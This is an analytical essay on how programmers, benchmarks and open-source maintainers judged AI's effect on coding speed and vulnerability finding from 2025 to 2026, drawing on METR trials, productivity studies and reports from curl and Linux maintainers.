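The developers were good judges of their work in other respects. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also tracked their time accurately. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the times the developers reported. They did not notice the slowdown even though it was present in their own reported times.

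One reason is that nobody does the same task twice. Bezos could check his company's figure by timing a phone call, but a developer who has just fixed a bug with AI can't time the same fix without it. Comparing different tasks helps little because their lengths vary so much. The average developer in the trial completed about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total, so the margin of error for one person is about four times as wide as for the whole group. Chance alone would typically shift one developer's result by roughly 30% in either direction, so even a developer who analysed their own records perfectly could not have detected a 19% slowdown.

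Developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the results and doing nothing visible on screen. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another admitted not really thinking about some of the problems. But a third noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this explanation unclear.

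Experience did not correct the developers' mistake because they got quick feedback on their code but none on how AI affected their speed. Over the whole study, their average estimate of the speed-up fell only from 24% to 20%.

The misjudgement may have caused some of the slowdown. Developers were free to ignore the AI on any task. If they had known when it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and on average they should have been no slower than without it.

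### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers are a small sample, and the low end of the confidence interval is a slowdown of only 2%. The researchers got similar results when they used other statistical methods and when they left out developers who didn't finish all their assigned tasks. They also say that their developers don't represent most software work. The evidence that people misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers were wrong by 22 percentage points.

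A more important objection is that these developers knew their code unusually well, which left AI little to add. Becker and colleagues treat this as part of the explanation for the result. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the developers had often done before. By contrast, one developer who was new to a tool thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The size of the projects also made the AI less useful, and it often lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and most said they often had to make major changes to its code. The researchers say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

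Critics also argued that the developers had too little practice with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Willison (2025) suspected that the trial had mainly measured the slowdown from learning a new way of working, and noted that a quarter of the participants had sped up. METR replies that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest, and that the slowdown did not shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had had over 100 hours. Including them brings the estimate for the most experienced users to roughly zero, but two people are too few to show the effect of long practice.

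### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
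| Second trial, returning developers (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new estimates are consistent with no effect, but both are probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting jobs that would take them 20 hours alone but only two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

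A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI saves 10% on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The true saving is 31%, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

Task times had also become less reliable, because some developers worked on another task while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR (2026) concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

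A developer who turns down paid work to avoid coding without AI must value the tools, so a refusal is more convincing than a remark in a survey. But it doesn't show that AI saves time. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down. They may have kept it because it made work easier, or because they believed it was faster. Developers who are used to AI may also find coding without it unpleasant, or have lost some of their skill at doing so. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

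The increase in refusals is more informative than any single refusal. No developer raised the problem while METR was recruiting for the first trial, though one said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another. Better tools are the most likely reason refusals had increased by late 2025, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

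The slowdown measured in 2025 no longer describes current tools, because it came from models that developers have since replaced several times and from a way of working in which a person mostly used AI on one task at a time. The developers who returned for the second trial went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up, even though the selection of tasks hid some of the benefit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that more recent models speed developers up materially. The confidence intervals alone would not justify so firm a claim, but it is reasonable because the bias understated the speed-up.

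METR has looked for ways to replace the trial. In one, METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as an upper bound. This method doesn't require people to work without AI, but it relies on a model's estimate of how long they would have taken instead of a measurement.

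### Code written and software shipped

Another approach is to count what developers produce. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the goal was set, which is 2.09 times as many.

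AI may not have caused the whole increase. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. But developers chose how much to use it, and those who produce more code for other reasons also use more AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

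The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the developers did not split their work into smaller pieces to inflate the count, even though an official target gave them a reason to. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. This fits METR's explanation that large, mature projects were hard for AI.

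Colleagues who review code bore much of the burden. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review expanded. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues warn that this is a crude measure of quality. A developer who felt twice as productive could have been right about their own output without noticing the extra work for reviewers.

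A larger study found smaller gains in finished software than in code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as a person types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding ones that work on their own brought it to 180%.

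| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when to release it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all). If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, one stage of the model becomes:

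output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code from its pre-AI level raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would add almost nothing beyond that.

The researchers also counted new apps in four online marketplaces and found more of them overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The apps may have been low quality, or users may have needed more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use.

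Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". The study's findings are consistent with these reports, since developers may be right about how much faster they write code and still overestimate how much more software reaches users. That would be a different mistake from the one in METR's first trial, where developers misjudged how long the task itself took them.

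### What an estimate of uplift is worth

Self-reports are nonetheless the most common evidence of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found that positive effects were more common in what people perceived than in objective results.

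Programmers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers completed a small, standardised task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They finished 56% faster than programmers without Copilot, but estimated their gain at about 35%. The confidence interval for the measured gain ran from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been right. Still, no fixed correction, such as subtracting 40 points, would turn a perceived speed-up into the actual one.

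People's estimates also depend on what they think they are estimating. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. This may be because people use AI for jobs that would have taken days without it, but that they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

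METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and employers receive much of the benefit.

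An expert programmer can therefore be bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, and the same caution applies to AI companies' employees when they estimate their own uplift. If most users would report a speed-up whether or not they had one, the likelihood ratio of such a report is close to 1. But the trial gives no reason to doubt programmers when they say what a model built, whether it worked or how long they spent on it. An error of 40 percentage points can also make a 20% slowdown look like a 20% gain, but it matters less when the claimed gain is large. If a developer says that AI cut a familiar 20-hour job to two hours, a 90% reduction, the same error would still leave a 50% reduction.

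## Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Between November 2025 and February 2026, many experienced programmers said that coding agents had suddenly begun to work. A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop, writing and testing code with software tools until it marks the job as finished. The programmers mostly described jobs that agents could now complete, and people judge that more accurately than they judge how much time AI saves them. Benchmark scores from those months showed fast progress but were too noisy to show whether there had been a jump. The most likely explanation is that agents were already improving quickly and crossed a threshold of usefulness, though the data can't rule out a sudden gain equal to several months of progress.

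### What programmers reported

Three companies released new models within a week. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed in December.

One of the earliest comparisons found no clear difference. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes using a preview of Opus 4.5 to rewrite large parts of sqlite-utils, his database software. In two days the model did most of the work on 20 commits that changed 39 files. The preview expired before he had finished, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He thought Opus 4.5 was excellent, but could not say with confidence that his work had shown a meaningful difference between the two models.

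Martin Alderson also "noticed absolutely no difference" between the two models at first. His article *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?* describes two changes he noticed after using them for longer. Gemini 3 Pro could design attractive websites, whereas earlier models had produced plain pages full of emojis. Opus 4.5 could work for an hour or more before he had to stop it and correct a serious mistake, which felt about five times as long as before.

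The most quoted account came from Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that existing agents "just don't work" and estimated that solving their problems would take about a decade. In late December he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He suggested that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of roughly the past year (post reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman, *Karpathy*, 2026).

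In January, Andrej Karpathy said that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models that stayed coherent and kept going through long tasks. His example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He still advised people to watch agents closely, because they acted on wrong assumptions and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

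Some sceptics changed their minds too. Willison's *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* quotes Max Woolf, who had doubted coding agents. Woolf called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models released months earlier, and complained that nobody could say so without sounding like a promoter. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had thought AI coding was "garbage" each time he tried it over two years. In January he described using Claude Code to build a polished lighting application for three people in a few days.

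Willison filed these accounts under a label that presupposes a turning point, so the collection shows that quite different people noticed a change, but not how many noticed none. The accounts were also not fully independent, since programmers read one another's writing. Months later, Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, explained the change by quoting Willison's description of it.

### What the benchmarks tested

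The standard coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source Python projects. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 76.2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9%. Opus 4.5 therefore beat Sonnet 4.5 by 3.7 percentage points. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports a 4.3-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 at Opus 4.5's highest effort setting.

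The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the 3.7-point gap is about 19 more solved tasks and about a sixth fewer failures. The choice of tasks alone could typically shift the gap by up to about 2.5 points. The broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks, showed even less sign of a leap. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Opus 4.5 scored 70, tied with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro at 73.

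Neither measure tested what Alderson had noticed. He knew of no benchmark for taste in design, and suggested having a panel of designers rank screenshots. WebDev Arena, a sister site of Chatbot Arena, already did something close to this by having people vote for the better of two websites built by unnamed models. But none of the standard coding and mathematics tests measured how good a page looked.

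Alderson watches an agent work and interrupts it to change the plan. His other observation, that he needed to interrupt less often, was harder to test. Benchmarks normally let the model work without intervention and mark the result as a pass or a fail. The closest measure was METR's time horizon, but it is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work unaided. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon, writing for METR, also notes that the suite contained no tasks in which a model exchanges several messages with a person. Alderson's hour of uncorrected work therefore can't be compared with a time horizon.

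Anthropic published some evidence closer to Alderson's experience. One customer reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in using tools and building software, a much larger drop than the one-sixth reduction in failures on SWE-bench Verified. But Anthropic selected the customer comments for a product launch, so they can't show what a typical customer found.

Anthropic also gives an example of a benchmark that marked a good answer as wrong. In a simulated airline, a customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The rules forbade this, so a model was supposed to refuse. Opus 4.5's solution was to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights, which the rules allowed. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers had not thought of it.

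### Whether the scores could have shown a step

METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December, 25 days after the model came out. The time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had published, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Whether this was a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. In late September, METR's David Rein had put the horizon of current models at about two hours and the doubling time at seven months (Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). Results since 2024 already suggested a shorter doubling time of about four months.

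The table projects each trend from GPT-5 to 24 November, the day Opus 4.5 came out. GPT-5 had come out 109 days earlier and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Assumption | Horizon on 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| One doubling every seven months | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| One doubling every four months | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| One doubling every four months, plus a step worth six months of progress | 12 hours |
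| METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) |

The central estimate is close to the four-month trend, but the interval includes all three forecasts and runs from about five months behind the faster trend to about nine months ahead of it. The score therefore could not distinguish a six-month jump from no jump. In a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks and said a horizon above 20 hours would be surprising. Comparisons between models are slightly more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, the METR author wrote of having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

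Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and METR published an estimate of its time horizon on 20 February. The METR researcher Joel Becker recalled the estimate as about 14.5 hours. A correction to the statistical method in March lowered it to about 12 hours, with an interval of about five to 66 hours. The four-month trend from GPT-5 predicted about 6.5 hours, so the central estimate was nearly four months ahead of the trend, but the prediction was within the interval. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend for tasks completed half the time, and on it or slightly below for tasks completed 80% of the time.

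METR's staff warned people not to read too much into the Opus 4.6 result. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote, as quoted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR replaced its usual curve with other reasonable ones, some of which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It also estimated that correcting for errors in the human working times might lower them by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0 to 60%. Most of the reasonable changes lowered the estimates, which slightly weakens the case that Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend.

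*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's task suite can show a trend over several years but not over a few months. It points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the two came out 15 months apart and the later model was plainly more capable. By that standard, nobody should have expected the scores to settle whether coding agents improved suddenly in a single winter.

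### A step or a threshold

On 4 January 2026, six weeks after finding no difference, Willison (2026) called November an inflection point, when models improved incrementally but crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up many harder coding problems. Karpathy similarly described "some kind of threshold of coherence".

METR's figures show how such a crossing could happen without a departure from the trend. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. The two horizons determine a model's fitted curve, and so its chance of success on a task of any length.

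| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% | 79% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the chance of success barely changed on half-hour tasks but rose by more than half on eight-hour tasks. Suppose a programmer will give an agent an eight-hour job if it has at least a 40% chance of success, because a failed attempt wastes only the time needed to check it. That programmer would have given no such jobs to GPT-5 but would give all of them to Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5's time horizon was close to the four-month trend.

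This could also explain why the two models seemed alike at first. Alderson began to see a difference when he gave Opus 4.5 complex jobs that he would have had to supervise closely with Sonnet 4.5. Willison's leftover problems may have been short enough for either model to handle, though his post doesn't give their length.

The fitted curves smooth over some irregular results. One comment on METR's result noted that Opus 4.5 had completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16 hours. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. The nearly flat 80% figure is therefore weak evidence against programmers' claims that agents had become more reliable.

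The case for a step is stronger if Opus 4.5 is compared with earlier Claude models. Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks before it, had a horizon of 2 hours 2 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), slightly below the older GPT-5. Opus 4.5's horizon on the same tasks was more than twice as long, while one doubling every four months would have added less than 40% in eight weeks. Someone who used only Claude could have seen a real jump because Anthropic had caught up after falling behind, even if the best models across the industry were on schedule. But the intervals for these two models also overlap, and Willison's direct comparison counts against a large difference on his kind of work.

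A faster pace at Anthropic became more plausible in November 2026, when METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up starting in October 2025. But even if the pace had doubled that October, Opus 4.5 would have been less than two months ahead of the trend when it was released on 24 November. That lead would be too small to turn agents from useless into useful unless they were already near a threshold.

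### Tools, prices and holidays

The software programmers used to work with the new models was also changing. On the day it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic improved the planning mode in Claude Code and let users of its desktop app run several sessions in parallel. Fowler credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", meaning the software around the model. In his December post, Karpathy listed many such additions, including subagents, memory and plugins, and dated them to the past year.

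METR had already tested part of this explanation. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), it ran Opus 4.5 both in Claude Code and in a much simpler program in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each program did better. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than chance. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex tool beat METR's own program in only 14.5% of the samples, but this difference was not significant either.

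In METR's test, the elaborate tools added little when a model worked alone. METR notes that people mostly use them interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes, and the test could not measure whether the tools made checking easier. Better tools may explain some of Alderson's experience, but they can't be the main reason that agents completed long jobs unaided.

Price and access changed more abruptly than the tools. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 per million tokens of input and from $75 to $25 per million tokens of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) It also removed the special limits on Opus and gave many subscribers about as much use of it as they had had of Sonnet. Some people who had rationed their use of Anthropic's best model could now use it all day. For them, part of the sudden improvement would have come from the lower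 prices and looser limits.

The holidays also gave people time to experiment. Karpathy later said that he had more time for the tools in December because he was on a break. This may explain why he dated the change to December when others dated it to November. But it can't explain Alderson's report, which came soon after the release, or why the new habits lasted. Code contributions by Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, rose in December and stayed high in January and February, according to his public record. If spare time were the only cause, interest should have faded when people went back to work, though one executive's record is weak evidence about programmers in general.

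The shock of first use explains some accounts better than others. Ashworth had tried AI coding only occasionally, so he saw many months of progress at once when he returned to it. His astonishment, though sincere, is weak evidence of when the progress happened. Alderson, by contrast, used Sonnet 4.5 regularly and had recent work for comparison. The writer Paul Ford had long found Claude Code helpful and said that it "suddenly got much better" in November. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer's account, describes two improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. The programmer estimated that AI had helped with 20% of the coding work in August and about 60% after the second improvement.

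Karpathy's claim that agents did not work before December was too strong. In November, before he had tried Opus 4.5, the programmer Sean Goedecke was already using OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex for most tasks. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, he called GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex very strong at agentic work. Karpathy's interview shows that he doubted agents in October, so he did not invent that opinion afterwards. But agents may have started working for other people's projects at a different time. Willison and Fowler also misdated GPT-5.2 to November, which suggests that people later remembered several weeks of releases as a single moment.

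### What revenue and usage added

Customer spending is better evidence of lasting usefulness than excited posts. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. At its earlier rate of about tenfold a year, revenue would have grown only 1.8-fold in that time. Revenue across the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of about eightfold in early 2026.

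The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year. Todd thinks coding agents may have caused the increase. Customers were paying for far more AI than before, which makes it unlikely that programmers were merely repeating a fashionable opinion.

We can't tell from revenue which explanation was right, because a threshold crossing, a step and a lower price can all bring in customers. The revenue also came too late to date the change precisely, and by February Opus 4.6 was adding to demand. Todd warned that Anthropic might be taking customers from OpenAI and could not keep growing so fast once it had caught up. Buying a tool also doesn't prove that it saves time, as the programmers who kept using Cursor after METR's trial showed.

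Most of the evidence suggests that agents became good enough for many longer jobs late in 2025, helped by Anthropic catching up with its rivals and by cheaper access to its best model. The programmers were right to treat the change as important, but they had much less reason to claim, as Woolf did, that models had become ten times better within months.

### The opposite mistake over GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people made the opposite judgement. Goedecke recalls a very negative mood and a consensus that the model wasn't strong. But METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, according to *tdko's Shortform*. The gain over o3 took just under four months, a rate of one doubling every six and a half months, in line with METR's long-term trend.

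To tdko, the figures were strong evidence against forecasts of ever-faster growth. GPT-5 solved about 75% of SWE-bench Verified, while one prominent forecast was 85% by the end of August. GPT-5 was on the long-term trend, but it disappointed people who had expected faster progress.

Frequent releases made the progress harder to see, because users compare each new model with last month's, which they are already used to. Suppose a user notices an improvement only if a model can handle tasks twice as long as the last one could. Six releases that each extend the length by 50% would all go unnoticed, although together they would multiply it by about 11. Someone who skipped the first five releases and then tried the sixth would report a large jump.

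On METR's enlarged task suite, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. But o3 had already reached 121 minutes, so for a programmer who switched from o3 to GPT-5, the horizon less than doubled.

Improvements were also hard to notice in ordinary conversation. Alderson found that he preferred a fast answer to a slightly better one in everyday chat, and concluded that he was terrible at judging models that way. Goedecke compares the problem to chess, where a weak player loses to both a computer from the early 1980s and a modern one, and so can't tell that the modern one is far stronger. A model's advantage may appear only on difficult work, and it takes time to do enough of that work and check the results.

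METR's enlarged suite also changed the comparison between the disappointing release and the celebrated one.

| Gain in time horizon | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From o3 to GPT-5 (113 days) | 47% | 77% |
| From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 (109 days) | 109% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 was the larger advance on the original tasks, as the programmers' reports would suggest, but GPT-5 was the larger advance on the enlarged suite. METR considers the enlarged suite an improvement, but the confidence intervals are too wide to establish which gain was larger. Goedecke had reversed his opinion of GPT-5 by November, after using it for real work, and Willison reversed his of Opus 4.5 by January. In both cases, several weeks of work was a more useful guide than the first impression, whatever the size of the underlying advance.

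## Software security in the spring of 2026

The programmers who praised coding agents that winter were mostly judging their own work from memory. Open-source maintainers soon had better evidence, because they check whether the security flaws that strangers report to them are real. In 2025 they complained that AI was burying them in worthless reports, but in March 2026 several of them said the reports had suddenly become good. They noticed this using tools that anyone could buy, shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The maintainers gave the first reliable public signal that AI had become useful for finding flaws, but they could not have shown how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

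### From junk reports to real ones

curl is a program for transferring data over networks, and phones, cars, televisions and other devices hold more than 20 billion copies of it. In 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained that the project had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help" (OSnews reprinted the complaint). That July Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", or unchecked machine output, and that only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk in early February in which Stenberg said that about one report in six used to be real, but now it was one in 20 or 30. curl had just stopped paying rewards for reports because of the junk.

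The change came in March. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities. Many more reports than before described real bugs that had no effect on security.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, went through a similar change. In late 2025 one of its senior maintainers, Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, counted about one AI-hallucinated report a week. He also mentioned a real bug whose finders had used an AI tool, checked the bug and supplied a patch. Willison (2026) quotes longer-term figures from Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports.

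| Period | curl | Linux kernel security list |
|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | About one report in six real | 2 to 3 reports a week |
| 2025 | About 2 reports a week by July, 5% of them real vulnerabilities | About 10 a week, with slop making up the increase |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by late May; 15% to 16% real vulnerabilities in April | 5 to 10 a day, most of them correct |

curl's share of real vulnerabilities had only returned to its old level, but the project was now receiving far more reports. Two reports a week at 5% give one real vulnerability about every ten weeks, while seven a week at 15% give about one a week. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) expected curl to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of the year before the end of June. It had published 188 in its whole history up to early May.

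Other people had noticed the same thing. On 26 March hanno (2026), a security specialist who admits a bias towards stories of AI failing, wrote of running out of reasons to doubt that AI tools had become very good at finding vulnerabilities. Kroah-Hartman replied that the change was real, and Stenberg agreed. A developer of systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, said that the quality of the reports it received had risen sharply late in 2025. When Stenberg asked on social media in April, people from more than two dozen projects described the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had seen no change had little reason to answer it.

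The kernel's figures probably overstate how many security flaws people were finding. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, wrote in May that most of the reports from automated tools should have been reported as ordinary bugs. Many were also duplicates, because several people had run the same tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the duplicates had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. curl's count of confirmed vulnerabilities is more reliable, because it leaves out duplicates and ordinary bugs.

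### What the maintainers could judge

Maintainers work under the two conditions for skilled intuition, a regular environment and plenty of quick, clear feedback. At curl, three or four people examine each report, typically for half an hour to three hours. In May 2025 one report described an attack on curl in convincing detail, but it included fake output from a debugging tool and named a function that did not exist. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it because he was still inexperienced with such reports. By 2026 he had seen many more and knew how each had turned out.

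The maintainers had no obvious reason to overstate AI's abilities either. Stenberg had publicly attacked AI-written reports for a year. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* mentions a $2.5 million donation from Anthropic to open-source security, but the foundation announced it in April, after Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau had spoken. If Stenberg had a motive to exaggerate, it was to make the workload sound worse, since he wanted companies to pay for more developers. Anyone can check curl's published list of vulnerabilities.

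A change in the share of valid reports also shows up quickly. Suppose a project receives 25 independent reports in a month. The chance that four or more are valid is about 3% if 5% of all reports are valid, and about 53% if 15% are. Getting four or more valid reports therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 15 in favor of the higher rate. An alarm from the capability index has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 and takes two to three months to arrive.

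However, this evidence is about reports, which can improve for reasons other than better models. curl had stopped paying rewards, which might have driven away people hoping for easy money. But early data in February suggested that this had made little difference, and it can't explain the change at the kernel. curl had also returned to HackerOne, a service for handling reports, in March. Stenberg told etn.se's *New problem* that HackerOne had done almost nothing new and that projects not using it had seen the same change, and he credited better tools.

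More money and effort could explain some of the increase. When Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, hanno thought any team with unlimited funds could have done as well. That explanation became less convincing as valid reports reached projects everywhere. Effort alone should also have produced more junk reports, as it had in 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the tools crossed a threshold. In the February talk where he complained about slop, Stenberg also said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that every other method had missed. So skilled people who checked the results could already find real bugs with AI. By spring, many more people could do so, and their reports filled curl's inbox. Part of the surge may be temporary. *Significant raise of reports* (rgmoore, 2026) quotes Tarreau's suspicion that people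 were clearing a long backlog of old bugs. If so, the number of reports will fall when the backlog runs out, even if the tools keep improving.

### What people with early access found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced that it would give the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first members included Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model a step change in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With little human guidance, the model had found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and browsers, and often written working attacks that used them.

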